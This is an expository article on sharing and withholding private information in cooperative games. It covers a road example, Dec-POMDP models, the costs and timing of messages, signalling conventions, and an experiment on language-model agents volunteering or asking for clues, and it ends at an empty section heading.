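# Sharing and Withholding Private Information in Cooperative Games

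## What is a cooperative game with private information?

A cooperative game, sometimes called a "common-payoff game" or "team problem", is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. (Game theorists also use "cooperative game" for a different subject, the study of coalitions and binding agreements.) The players have private information when one of them knows or observes something that a partner does not. For example, two robots may have to find each other on the surface of a planet when each can sense only its own position, or two colleagues may plan a journey together when each has read a different half of the timetable.

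The subject began in economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to treat organisations scientifically and started with a particularly simple kind, which he called a team. In a 1972 book, he and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). Few real organisations fit this definition, but it is useful because it rules out conflicts of interest, so any problems that remain must come from what each member knows and how the members act on it.

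### The road game

Ben has to choose a road for himself and his teammate Ana. The north road earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. The south road always earns 6. The north road is blocked with probability 0.3, and only Ana knows whether it is blocked today. Ana and Ben both receive whatever Ben's choice earns.

The *state* of this game is the condition of the north road, open or blocked. An *observation* is what a player sees. Ana sees the state, and Ben sees no evidence of it. Ben's *actions* are going north and going south. Ana has no road to choose, so she can help only by conveying what she knows to Ben. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a player has observed to what the player does.

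Without a message from Ana, Ben observes the same thing whether the road is open or closed, so the only policies worth considering are always driving north and always driving south. Driving north earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, and driving south earns 6. So he drives north, and on three days in ten he earns nothing. If he knew what Ana knows, he would drive north when the road is open and south when it is closed, earning 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 on average. The difference of 1.8 is the value of communication, which is the increase in the team's expected payoff from a message before subtracting the message's cost.

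The game is unusually simple in one respect because Ana sees the entire state. More often, no agent sees all of it, a condition called partial observability.

### The general model

The standard mathematical model of such teams grew out of a model for one agent. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, an agent sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent gets an observation that may not reveal the state. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, extended this to several agents with separate observations. The result is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two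 agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it as ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩, where:

- S is a finite set of states, with a fixed starting state s⁰;
- A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to agents 1 and 2;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward to the team as a whole;
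- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of observations each agent can receive;
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after that move;
- T is the number of steps.

A local policy δᵢ maps agent i's own history of observations to an action. A joint policy is the pair δ = (δ₁, δ₂), and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over the T steps. The game is cooperative because both agents share a single reward R. The problem is hard because each agent's policy can use only what that agent has seen.

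The road game has two steps in the model. In the first step, the agents' actions have no effect, and the world moves from s⁰ to "open" with probability 0.7 or to "blocked" with probability 0.3. Ana observes the new state, and Ben observes a blank. In the second step, Ben picks a road and the reward R is 10, 0 or 6. Ben's only possible history is the blank, so his local policy can specify only one road.

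Larger games are much harder to solve. An MDP can be solved in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A POMDP is harder (PSPACE-complete). Bernstein and colleagues proved that a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents and a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it, and any exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

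Their proof shows where the difficulty comes from. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one correct tiling of the grid, in which neighbouring tiles have to match. Neither agent knows its partner's square, so its rule for naming tiles has to work for every square the partner might have. The only way never to lose is for both agents to follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid, which may be extremely hard to find. If the agents can tell each other their squares, the task is much easier, because they need only two tiles that fit each other.

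### Why a shared goal is not enough

Partners who want the same thing may still not be able to tell each other everything that matters. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents share everything while they plan, since nothing in a cooperative system usually prevents it. But the agents make their observations later, when they are already apart.

In the road game a little preparation is enough, because both players know that only the north road is in question and that Ana can see it. Without that knowledge, the shared payoff helps much less. Suppose Ana has been driving around all morning and knows that the north road is blocked, that the bakery has closed early and that a bridge in the west has a height limit. Which of these facts is worth passing on depends on where Ben is going and what he is driving, which Ben knows and Ana does not. If Ben does not know that Ana passed the north road,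 he has no reason to ask her about it, and he will take her silence as no news when he might otherwise have taken it as good news. Ben then ends up at the roadblock even though neither of them is hiding anything.

Even the goal can be private. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-player Dec-POMDP between a human and an AI assistant. Both receive the same reward, but it depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, so the assistant shares the human's goal without knowing exactly what it is. Each may also see parts of the world that the other cannot. So "Ana does not know what Ben needs" can mean that Ana has missed a detail of Ben's plans, or that she does not know which outcomes count as good.

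### Free messages, costly messages and telling actions

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if a team's messages are cheap talk and reveal the full state, and the agents' observations are independent of each other, then the agents do best to communicate constantly. Every agent then sees the full state, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

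Most messages use bandwidth, risk being overheard by a competitor, or take computation to choose. Goldman and Zilberstein model these costs by adding to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages Σ and a function C_Σ that gives the cost of sending each one. They call the result a Dec-POMDP-Com. At each step an agent acts, observes and then sends a message, so its local policy consists of a rule for acting and a rule for communicating. Σ includes a null message, which means sending nothing and has zero cost, but can still be informative. If Ana and Ben have agreed that she phones only when the road is blocked, Ben can infer from her silence that the road is clear and go north. For the classes of problem they analysed, adding this kind of communication did not change the worst-case difficulty.

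An agent can also inform a partner without sending a message, by doing something the partner will see. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. In their example, two robots agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. The second robot can then tell the first where to meet by choosing its position. Ana could similarly inform her partner by parking her van across the turning to the north road. Even if there is no charge for communicating this way, she can't use the van elsewhere while it is parked there.

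Private information differs from information that both agents can observe. If two robots can both see the weather, they can agree in advance to meet at one place in sunshine and another in rain. They can then coordinate without telling each other what the weather is.

### How a signal gets its meaning

So far we have assumed that Ben understands Ana's signal. The philosopher David Lewis examined that assumption in his 1969 book *Convention*, using a model that *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) sets out in detail. In the model, a sender, like Ana, sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, while a receiver, like Ben, sees only the signs but can act, and the action matters to both. Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern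 if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, so that Paul Revere would know which defence to prepare.

Suppose Ana can hang out a red flag or a white one, and that flags are free. The team's average payoff depends on her rule and Ben's together:

| Ana's rule | Ben: south on red, north on white | Ben: north on red, south on white | Ben: always north | Ben: always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
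| Red if blocked, white if open | 8.8 | 4.2 | 7 | 6 |
| White if blocked, red if open | 4.2 | 8.8 | 7 | 6 |
| Always white | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Two different codes reach 8.8, and nothing about the flags favours either one. If Ana uses one code and Ben interprets her flags by the other, they get 4.2, which is much worse than if Ben had ignored her. Even a truthful, fully informed partner can do harm if the receiver uses the wrong code.

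Ana and Ben can get stuck in the bottom row. If Ana always hangs the white flag, Ben can do no better than always driving north, and if Ben always drives north, Ana can't improve the result by changing her flags. Neither gains by changing their rule alone, so the pair is in a Nash equilibrium at 7, which is 1.8 less than they could get. To do better, they have to change both rules at once.

Lewis assumed rational players who know a great deal about one another. Brian Skyrms later showed that signalling requires much less than this. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain, natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful individuals can all stabilise this kind of signalling in some cases, because each side's rule adapts to the other's. They also distinguish two functions of signals. In the road game, the flag matches an act to a state of the world. If Ana also had to drive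 somewhere and the payoff depended on both destinations, a signal would have to match one act to another, and it would express an intention more than report a fact.

### What changes when interests conflict

Now suppose that Ana owns a café on the south road, earns 1 whenever Ben drives past, and gets nothing from his delivery. She will say "blocked" whatever she has seen. Ben knows this, so he learns nothing from her report and drives north for his average of 7, while Ana earns nothing. Honest reports would have been better for both of them, with 8.8 for Ben and 0.3 for Ana, but she has no way to commit to honesty. If Ben believed her reports, she would gain by saying "blocked" whenever the north road was open.

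A wide range of games lies between this case and the shared payoff, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of them. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both, and their preferences are close but not identical. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a small numerical version. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants an action equal to the truth, the sender wants one that is 3/16 higher, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, since the action would then miss her ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. The receiver therefore cannot trust exact reports, but can sometimes trust vaguer ones. If the sender may say only "lower half" or "upper half", and the four values have suitable probabilities, a lie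 moves the action so far past her ideal that she prefers to tell the truth.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the possible values fall into intervals in every equilibrium, and the sender reveals only which interval contains the true value. If the two parties settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are.

Wolitzky notes that when the sender and receiver have the same preferences, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. But every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, as when Ana always shows the white flag. A shared payoff therefore removes the motive to mislead but does not guarantee that the partners will reach the equilibrium in which they understand each other.

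### Common ground

To understand each other, partners need common ground, which is what they both know, know that they both know, and understand in the same way. A strict version of this idea is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis introduced this notion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

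*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes common ground as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions", and calls the process of adding to it *grounding*. On this account, a speaker has told a listener something only once the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without hearing the words, or may have heard the words but missed the meaning. For example, if Ana calls out "it's blocked", Ben might hear every word but wrongly think she means the drain.

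None of this arises in the Dec-POMDP-Com, because messages arrive instantly and the agents share a language. If Ana and Ben are people, or agents that talk in ordinary language, Ana's knowledge of the road becomes useful only once Ben understands her, and she can rely on that only when she has some sign that he does.

If every acknowledgement needed another, Ana would have to show that she heard Ben's "okay", Ben would have to show that he heard her reply, and so on forever. Clark and Brennan argue that some evidence of understanding needs no reply of its own. If Ben says "I'll take the south road, then", he shows that he understood while moving the conversation on. Steady attention can also show understanding without a word. People stop checking when they believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", even if they aren't certain. A telephone number therefore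 needs more checking than a piece of gossip.

How partners check also depends on how much effort it takes. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total work that speaker and listener do, which is why a speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener help fix it. The easiest method varies with the medium. Face to face, people can say "okay" with almost no effort and at exactly the right moment, but when they type it on a shared screen, it is hard to time and may interrupt the other person mid-sentence.

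## When is private information worth sending, and which agent should send it?

Information has value to a partner only if it changes what the partner does. In the road game, the north road is open on seven days in ten. Ben would go north on those days anyway, so a message from Ana changes nothing. On the other three days, he would drive to the roadblock and earn 0 without a message, but with one he takes the south road and earns 6. The message is therefore worth 6 on three days in ten and nothing on the rest, which makes the average value of communication 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

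Suppose now that every message costs the team c, whoever sends it.

| Policy | Expected cost | Payoff after cost | Beats never talking if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speaks | 0 | 7 | – |
| Ana reports every day | c | 8.8 − c | c < 1.8 |
| Ana speaks only if the road is blocked | 0.3c | 8.8 − 0.3c | c < 6 |
| Ben asks, and Ana answers only if it is blocked | 1.3c | 8.8 − 1.3c | c < 1.38 |

Under every rule that involves talking, Ben ends up knowing the state of the road, so he drives equally well and the rules differ only in how many messages they use. Phoning only about roadblocks uses the fewest, so it is the best of these rules whatever the penalty c per message. If c is 2, a daily report leaves the team with 6.8, which is worse than never talking, while calls about roadblocks leave it with 8.2. Ben's question is unnecessary here because Ana already knows what he would ask.

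Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, turn this comparison into a formula. They subtract the cost within the definition of the value of communication, so an agent should speak whenever the result is above zero. For agent i in local state sᵢ, with a partner j whose state sⱼ it can only estimate, the net value is

Σ P(sⱼ) × [V*(sᵢ, sⱼ) − C − V(sᵢ, sⱼ)],

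summed over the states the partner might be in. V* is the team's expected payoff if the agents pool what they know and plan again, V is their payoff if they carry on as before, and C is the cost of the exchange. On a blocked day Ana gets 6 − c − 0, so she should phone if c is below 6. On an open day she gets 10 − c − 10 = −c, so she should not.

Some working systems use a rougher version. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) analyses the rule in STEAM, a program for coordinating teams of agents. When an agent sees that the team has reached its goal, it tells the others if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that they will fail to notice, C_mt is the penalty for the resulting miscoordination and C_c is the penalty for sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe compared this rule with an exact calculation of whether to communicate at that moment,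 and concluded that STEAM agents communicate too much in a significant range of settings. But the exact calculation sums over every possible future, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### What silence tells Ben

When Ana phones only about roadblocks, Ben can infer from her silence that the road is open. It helps to choose the rule so that silence means the more common case. If the north road were blocked on seven days in ten, Ben would go south by default, and Ana should phone on the three days when it is open.

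The weakness of this arrangement is that when Ben hears nothing, he can't tell whether the road is clear or a call was lost. If a fraction q of calls fail to arrive, the average payoff before costs falls to 8.8 − 1.8q, because Ben goes north and earns 0 instead of 6 on a blocked day when the call is lost. Daily reports are no better if Ben ignores a missing one, but he can at least see that it is missing and phone Ana. The pair can get some of that protection at a lower cost if Ben acknowledges each roadblock call, so that Ana knows to try again if she hears nothing. When the calls arrive, this costs 0.6c on average, compared with c for daily reports.

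They could also reverse the code, so that Ana phones only when the road is open and silence sends Ben south. A lost call then never sends him into a roadblock, though it can send him south needlessly. The average payoff is 8.8 − 2.8q, minus 0.7c for calls, which is worse than under the original code. But suppose the van gets stuck at the roadblock and the team loses 20. Under the original code, a lost warning now lowers the payoff by 26, or 7.8q on average, and with c = 1 the reversed code is better once more than 8% of calls are lost. The larger the loss at the roadblock, the stronger the case for the reversed code.

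### Ten roads

So far Ana has known which fact Ben needs. Now suppose she knows the state of ten roads, each blocked with probability 0.3. Ben needs one of these roads, but Ana doesn't know which. He still has the same safe detour, worth 6.

If Ana sends a separate message about every blocked road, she sends three a day on average, for a total of 3c. If Ben asks about his road and she answers only when it is blocked, they send 1.3 messages on average, for a total of 1.3c. With n roads, telling takes 0.3n messages on average, so asking takes fewer once there are five or more roads. Each report is also worth less, only 0.6 on average, because a roadblock has a one in ten chance of being on Ben's road. Ana should therefore volunteer nothing if c is above 0.6, but asking remains worthwhile until c reaches 1.38.

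Ben can also be the uncertain one. Suppose there is again a single road, but Ana passes it only one morning in five. If Ben asks every day, he gains 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 on average and spends slightly more than c, so asking is worthwhile only when c is below about 0.34. But when Ana does see a roadblock, phoning him is still worth 6.

The agent who can better tell that a message will matter should therefore start the exchange. Ana should speak up when she can predict what Ben needs. Ben should ask when he has good reason to think Ana knows the answer but can't guess the question. A mixture is often best. If Ben uses the same road for a five-day week, he can tell Ana on Monday which one it is and leave her to phone when it is blocked. The expected total is 2.5c, compared with 6.5c if he asks every day and 15c if she reports every blocked road.

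All this assumes that three reports cost three times as much as one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Designing Proactive Communication in Multi-Agent Teamwork*, by Zhang, Volz and colleagues, instead charges a fixed amount per message plus an amount that grows with its length. If only the fixed charge matters, Ana can list all the blocked roads in one call. At least one of the ten roads is blocked on 97% of days, so the expected cost is 0.97c, and telling now costs less than asking. If there is also a charge for each road mentioned, the list costs less only when the fixed charge is more than about five times the charge per road.

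Zhang and colleagues also consider timing, which the road game leaves out. In their example, a "carrier" searches for monsters called wumpuses and "fighters" shoot them. The carrier doesn't know when a fighter will next need a wumpus's location, and the fighter doesn't know when the carrier will next find one. A fighter who needs a location can ask, wait for news, or use the last location it heard, which may still help because each wumpus stays within a small territory. The carrier can volunteer a sighting or keep quiet. When asked, it can send its latest sighting, promise the next one, or decline. The value of the information depends on the delay and on how stale it is. Each side also has to estimate what the other will do, since a fighter who expects to hear soon has less reason to ask.

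### Choosing the moment to speak

In a longer task, the agents must decide at every step whether to speak now, later or not at all. In Goldman and Zilberstein's Dec-POMDP-Com model, an agent bases this decision on everything it has observed and every message it has received.

A model may penalize each sender for its own message, or penalize the team once for an exchange that one agent starts and in which both report. Goldman and Zilberstein use the joint exchange. They proved that if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state and all messages carry the same penalty, an agent that communicates needs to send only its latest observation. This no longer holds if the penalties differ. For example, a robot might do better to send one coordinate of its position, or just its distance from a landmark, if that message carries a smaller penalty.

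Finding the best rule for speaking is still very hard, so *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) proposed a shortcut called myopic-greedy, which takes as given how the agents act between messages. An agent compares the team's expected cost if nobody ever communicates with the expected cost if the agents communicate exactly once, at step t. It speaks at the earliest t for which the single exchange gives the lower expected cost. After the exchange, both agents know the full state, reset the clock and calculate again. The rule is myopic because each calculation assumes no further chance to talk. The policy takes only polynomial time to compute.

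In one test, two robots have to meet on a 10 × 10 grid, and each knows only its own position. A move succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The robots head for a point halfway between their last known positions, and they can choose a new halfway point whenever they exchange positions.

Suppose p is 0.5 and one robot has reached the meeting point while the other is still six squares away. If they don't communicate, the first robot waits an average of 6/0.5 = 12 steps. If they exchange positions and each walks three squares, Goldman and Zilberstein's equations give an average of 7.3 steps. The exchange is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for communicating is less than that of the 4.7 steps saved.

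In the experiments each step cost each robot 1, and an exchange cost 0.1, 1 or 10. When exchanges cost 0.1, the robots talked after two to four steps almost regardless of distance. At higher prices they waited longer, and longer still if they were far apart. With p = 0.4 and five squares between them, they talked at step 4 if an exchange cost 1 and at step 9 if it cost 10. At a distance of twelve squares and a cost of 10, they waited until step 16. The averages over 1,000 runs were:

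| Rule and cost of an exchange | Exchanges, p = 0.2 | Team payoff, p = 0.2 | Exchanges, p = 0.8 | Team payoff, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk at every step, free | 31.4 | −62.9 | 10.3 | −20.6 |
| Myopic-greedy, 0.1 | 21.1 | −63.8 | 4.6 | −20.7 |
| Myopic-greedy, 1 | 6.7 | −63.8 | 1.3 | −21.3 |
| Myopic-greedy, 10 | 0.4 | −68.9 | 0.3 | −22.2 |

With unreliable moves and a penalty of 1 per exchange, robots using the myopic-greedy rule did almost as well as robots that talked at every step, while talking about a fifth as often. These payoffs seem to leave out the penalty. If they included it, the penalized robots would have to have met sooner than robots that talked at every step without penalty, which is unlikely. Including the penalty gives payoffs of about −70.6 for the myopic-greedy rule and −94.3 for talking at every step.

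Goldman and Zilberstein also give a payoff of −104.9 for robots with p = 0.2 that never talk, which makes communication look far more valuable than it could have been. They calculated this figure for robots that start 18 squares apart. These robots close the gap by at most 0.4 squares per step on average, so they need an average of at least 45 steps however much they talk. The robots that talked constantly met after 31.4 steps, so they apparently started closer together. Over the full 18 squares, communication could cut the average journey from about 52 steps to 45 at best.

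Goldman and Zilberstein compared the myopic-greedy rule with a simpler one, in which a robot reports when it comes within a set distance of the meeting point. With the best distance for each setting, the simpler rule did slightly better when exchanges cost 10 and moves were reliable. With the worst distance, it always did worse than myopic-greedy, which doesn't require choosing a distance.

### When both agents could call

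With more than one agent, the myopic calculation is flawed because each agent assumes that its partner will never speak first. Becker and colleagues describe a couple cooking dinner, one of whom goes out for ingredients. Under the myopic rule, the one at home should keep phoning to check that the car hasn't broken down and the shop isn't out of stock. People don't do this, because they know the other person would call if something went wrong.

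Their numerical example has two exploring robots. The first finds a rock of type A or type B with equal probability, while the second is already on its way to a type A rock. The team earns 12 if the second robot collects a matching rock and 2 if it doesn't, and each exchange between the robots reduces that reward by C. If the first robot finds a type B rock, an exchange is worth 10 − C, so it will start one whenever C is below 10. The second robot doesn't know what the first has found, so it calculates the expected value of an exchange as 0.5 × 10 − C = 5 − C. If C is below 5, it starts an exchange every time, which reduces the team's reward by C. Leaving the decision to the first robot would reduce the reward by only 0.5C on average.

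Ben would make the same mistake in the road game. He values a call to Ana at 1.8 minus its cost, although on a blocked day she would have phoned him anyway. To correct this, each agent has to take into account that the other also decides when to speak. It then has to update its beliefs as the other stays silent, because it can rule out every situation in which the other would have called. Becker and colleagues got better results once they relaxed the myopic assumption in this way.

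Relying on a partner to call is safe only if the partner knows they are expected to. If Ana expects Ben to ask and Ben expects Ana to warn him, neither calls and Ben drives to the roadblock. This is another reason for agents to decide during planning, when they can still talk freely, who should call.

### Why free messages make planning easier

When sending messages carries no penalty, agents don't need to choose which ones to send. Pynadath and Tambe proved that a team whose members always broadcast everything they observe can do at least as well as a team with any other communication policy. Suppose that under some other policy Ana sometimes keeps quiet, or even lies. If she tells Ben everything instead, he can work out what she would have said under that policy and act exactly as he would have then. The extra information may also let him do better. The proof assumes that messages are instant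 and error-free, and that agents remember and can use everything they hear. A partner without those abilities may be better off with less information.

Once everyone knows everything that anyone has seen, a single planner could choose all the actions, and the team's problem becomes a problem for one agent. Pynadath and Tambe worked out how much easier that is. From easiest to hardest, the classes here are P, PSPACE and NEXP:

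| | Each agent sees the whole state | Only the combined observations reveal it | Even the combined observations don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, or messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE |

The middle column has the largest drop, and a proof by Bernstein and colleagues helps to explain it. They took a hard problem for two agents and added a third agent who sees the entire state but can do nothing. The team now knows the entire state, but the problem is just as hard as before because the third agent's knowledge never reaches the two who act. If the third agent could communicate without penalty, the problem would be in P. In the road game, Ana is in much the same position as this third agent.

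When each message carries a penalty, the problem is again at least as hard as it is without communication, because the penalty can be so high that the agents should never send one. Tasks like the robots' meeting, in which neither agent's moves affect what the other can do or see, are easier if each exchange also reveals the full state. An agent then has to remember only the last exchange, its own current position and the time. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that the problem in this case is NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier than NEXP-complete.

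This is why designers settle for approximations. Wang, Mehta and Olson point out that most methods for directly predicting a message's effect on the team's reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions. Some designers instead measure how much information a message contains, which is easier but can be a poor guide to its value. News of a roadblock is equally surprising whether or not Ben needs the road, but it is useful to him only if he does.

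### When the agents can talk only sometimes

In the Dec-POMDP-Com, an agent can always reach its teammates, but sending a message reduces the team's reward. Real agents may be out of range, or an opponent may be jamming their signals. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) model teams that can communicate only with some probability, which may depend on the state of the world and the agents' actions. They call the model an SDec-POMDP.

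In this model, each agent i has a time τᵢ until it can next share information. When τᵢ is zero, the agent's history of actions and observations goes into a common memory, and a joint policy uses this memory to choose the agent's action. When τᵢ is above zero, the agent acts on its own memory alone. The model reduces to the Dec-POMDP if the agents can never share, and to the case with a single planner if they can always share. The model also covers delayed and costly messages, and solving it is NEXP-complete, as with the Dec-POMDP. The main practical difference from the Dec-POMDP is that agents can take an action partly because it will let them share information later.

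Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the best possible policies for several small problems. In one, an aircraft and a boat must together collect a patient and deliver them to a hospital. They can talk only in certain positions where one has arrived and the other is one square short. Over seven steps, the team's expected value is 3.27 with no communication, 6.36 with these brief contacts and 6.62 with constant communication, so the brief contacts provide 92% of the gain from constant communication. Over six steps, communication hardly matters, with values of 3.18, 3.20 and 3.20.

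The benefit of limited communication varies greatly between problems. In one game, two agents must open the same one of two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. Whenever both listen, they have a 75% chance of sharing what they know. Over ten steps, this raises the expected payoff from 15.2 to 34.7, compared with 60.5 for constant communication. In a firefighting problem, agents can talk only while they are at the same house, and doing so does not improve their payoff.

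Where agents can communicate may matter as much as whether they can, as a problem with two Mars rovers shows. The rovers must take samples at two sites, where one rover is enough, and drill at two others, where both must work at once. Their expected reward over six steps is 18.62 without communication and 20.07 with constant communication. It stays at 18.62 if they can communicate only around the unfinished sampling sites, but rises to 20.06 if they can communicate only around the unfinished drilling sites.

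## Should agents volunteer information or wait to be asked?

When Ana knew about ten roads and Ben needed one, asking took fewer messages than telling, assuming both followed their rule perfectly. But language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose each action, often send the wrong message or send the same one twice, which can reverse the ranking of the rules.

The most direct test is a tabletop game called Einstein Puzzles, named after the classic logic puzzle. Two players face each other across a table with a bin in each corner and must put every block in its correct corner bin. Each player can reach the two corner bins on their own side and a shared bin in the middle, so a block that belongs on the far side has to pass through the middle. Each player starts with only some of the clues. Some clues give a block's corner, and others link two blocks that belong in the same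 row, column, diagonal or bin.

On each turn a player may move a block, share one clue, ask about one block, or pass. Sending a message therefore uses a turn that could have gone to moving a block, and the players have only 30 turns between them, or 40 in the largest games. If a player tries to put a block in the wrong corner, the move fails and the turn is lost, but the block can be tried elsewhere later.

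Suppose Ana knows where block 1 belongs and only Ben can put it there. Volunteering the clue takes one turn, while waiting for him to ask takes two, one for the question and one for the answer. Volunteering is therefore quicker whenever Ana picks the right clue. The researchers who built the game used a planning program to prepare training examples. The shortest solutions contained so much unprompted sharing that the researchers added slightly longer ones to give the models enough examples of asking.

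### Four sets of rules

The researchers trained three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on the planner's solutions. Some versions wrote out their reasoning before each action and others acted directly. The researchers also tested GPT-4o without training it, but had to give it a longer explanation of the game.

Each pair played under one of four sets of rules. "Provide-only" agents could volunteer clues but not ask for them. "Seek-only" agents could ask, but could share a clue only in reply to a question. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Llama 3.1 8B with written reasoning was the strongest model under the three sets of rules that allowed communication. The table gives its success rates and those of a silent version without the reasoning. The models trained only on games with four to six blocks, so the larger games were new to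 them.

| Rules for both agents | 4–6 blocks | 4–6 blocks, with verifier | 7–8 blocks | 7–8 blocks, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 58.7% | 89.3% | 31.0% | 76.0% |
| Seek only | 56.7% | 82.7% | 30.0% | 61.0% |
| Provide only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 11.5% | 41.0% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% | 31.0% | 43.5% |
| Neither, no written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% | 72.5% | 89.0% |

Without the verifier (explained below), agents that could both volunteer and ask for information did no better than agents that could only ask, as the two-point gap between them is within sampling error. Agents that could only volunteer information scored about 20 points lower than both groups, even though volunteering is faster when done well.

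Repetition explains much of this. In the message logs, about 42% of the provide-only agents' actions were messages, and 79% of those messages repeated a clue that one of the players had already shared, so a third of all their turns went on repetition. Among seek-only agents, less than 1% of shared clues were repeats, because the partner knew from the question which clue to send. Seek-only agents wasted some turns on unhelpful questions. About one question in eight concerned a block whose place the agent already knew, and about one in ten went unanswered.

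Agents that could both volunteer information and ask for it rarely asked. Questions made up about 2% of their actions and shared clues about 23%, and 60% of those clues were repeats. Frequent questions therefore can't explain these agents' good results, though being able to ask may still have helped on the few occasions when an agent was stuck.

### What the verifier adds

A *verifier* here is a program that checks an agent's actions against the rules and state of the game. The researchers built three. The first catches impossible moves, such as reaching for a bin on the far side. The second catches pointless messages, such as a repeated clue or a question about a block that is already in place. The third, the "reasoning verifier" in the table, does both and works out what the agent could have deduced from its clues and the conversation so far.

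The message verifier gives a rough idea of how much repetition mattered. It raised the success rate of provide-only agents from 37.0% to 46.0%, which closed about half of their gap with seek-only agents, whose rate barely changed, at 55.3%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from clues that were new but useless to the partner, and from agents that couldn't request a clue they needed.

With the reasoning verifier, agents that could both provide and seek information outperformed seek-only agents by 7 points in the smaller games and 15 in the larger ones. Having both options seems to help more once agents make fewer basic mistakes. But this verifier is hard to apply to other tasks. It relies on an explicit map of how the clues constrain each other, so a new kind of task needs new algorithms. It also assumes that an agent can attempt a bad action without lasting harm.

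### When the partners follow different rules

The researchers then paired agents with different rules, keeping the reasoning verifier on. An agent that could both seek and provide information succeeded in 89.3% of games with a partner like itself, 78.7% with either a seek-only or a silent partner, and 67.3% with a provide-only partner.

A provide-only agent paired with a seek-only agent succeeded in 41.0% of games. The seek-only agent shares its clues only when asked, and its partner cannot ask, so the pair has to guess where to put any blocks that depend on those clues. Two silent agents that wrote out their reasoning did better, at 54.3%. Ana and Ben have the same problem when she expects him to ask and he expects her to warn him, but the rules of the game prevent these agents from fixing it.

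A designer who has one agent wait to be asked must therefore make sure the other can and will ask. Giving both agents both options is the safer default, since it was the best of the arrangements with communication in the table and avoids this kind of deadlock.

### Why silence did so well

Awkwardly, Llama 3.1 8B agents that could neither communicate nor reason in writing solved 84.7% of the smaller games (bottom row of the table), far more than any communicating pair solved without a verifier. Silent Llama 3 8B agents solved 81.3% without the verifier and 97.7% with it.

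They could do this because the game shows whether a guess is right. A player who knows nothing about a block can try it in one corner and then the other. Those two tries settle whether the block belongs on that player's side, and they take as many turns as a question and its answer. The information a player gets from a rejected move is also always accurate. The training examples for silent agents included sequences in which a player tried one bin after another, and several models learned to do the same.

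The error counts fit this explanation. The silent Llama 3.1 agents got 30% of their moves wrong even though they had enough information to work out the right place, and another 18% were unlucky guesses. These agents finished most games without mastering the clues.

But trial and error was not reliable for every model. The silent Qwen agents solved only 34.7% of games, and when the silent Llama 3.1 agents wrote out their reasoning, their success rate fell from 84.7% to 38.3%. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that without messages or reasoning to produce, the model could put all its capacity into learning which moves usually work.

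The silent agents' score is therefore weak evidence of how they would do where mistakes have serious consequences. If a wrong placement broke the block or ended the game, guessing would be much less attractive and a clue from the partner would be much more useful. In the road game, Ben could also find out about the roadblock by driving to it, but he would earn nothing that day.

### Playing with people

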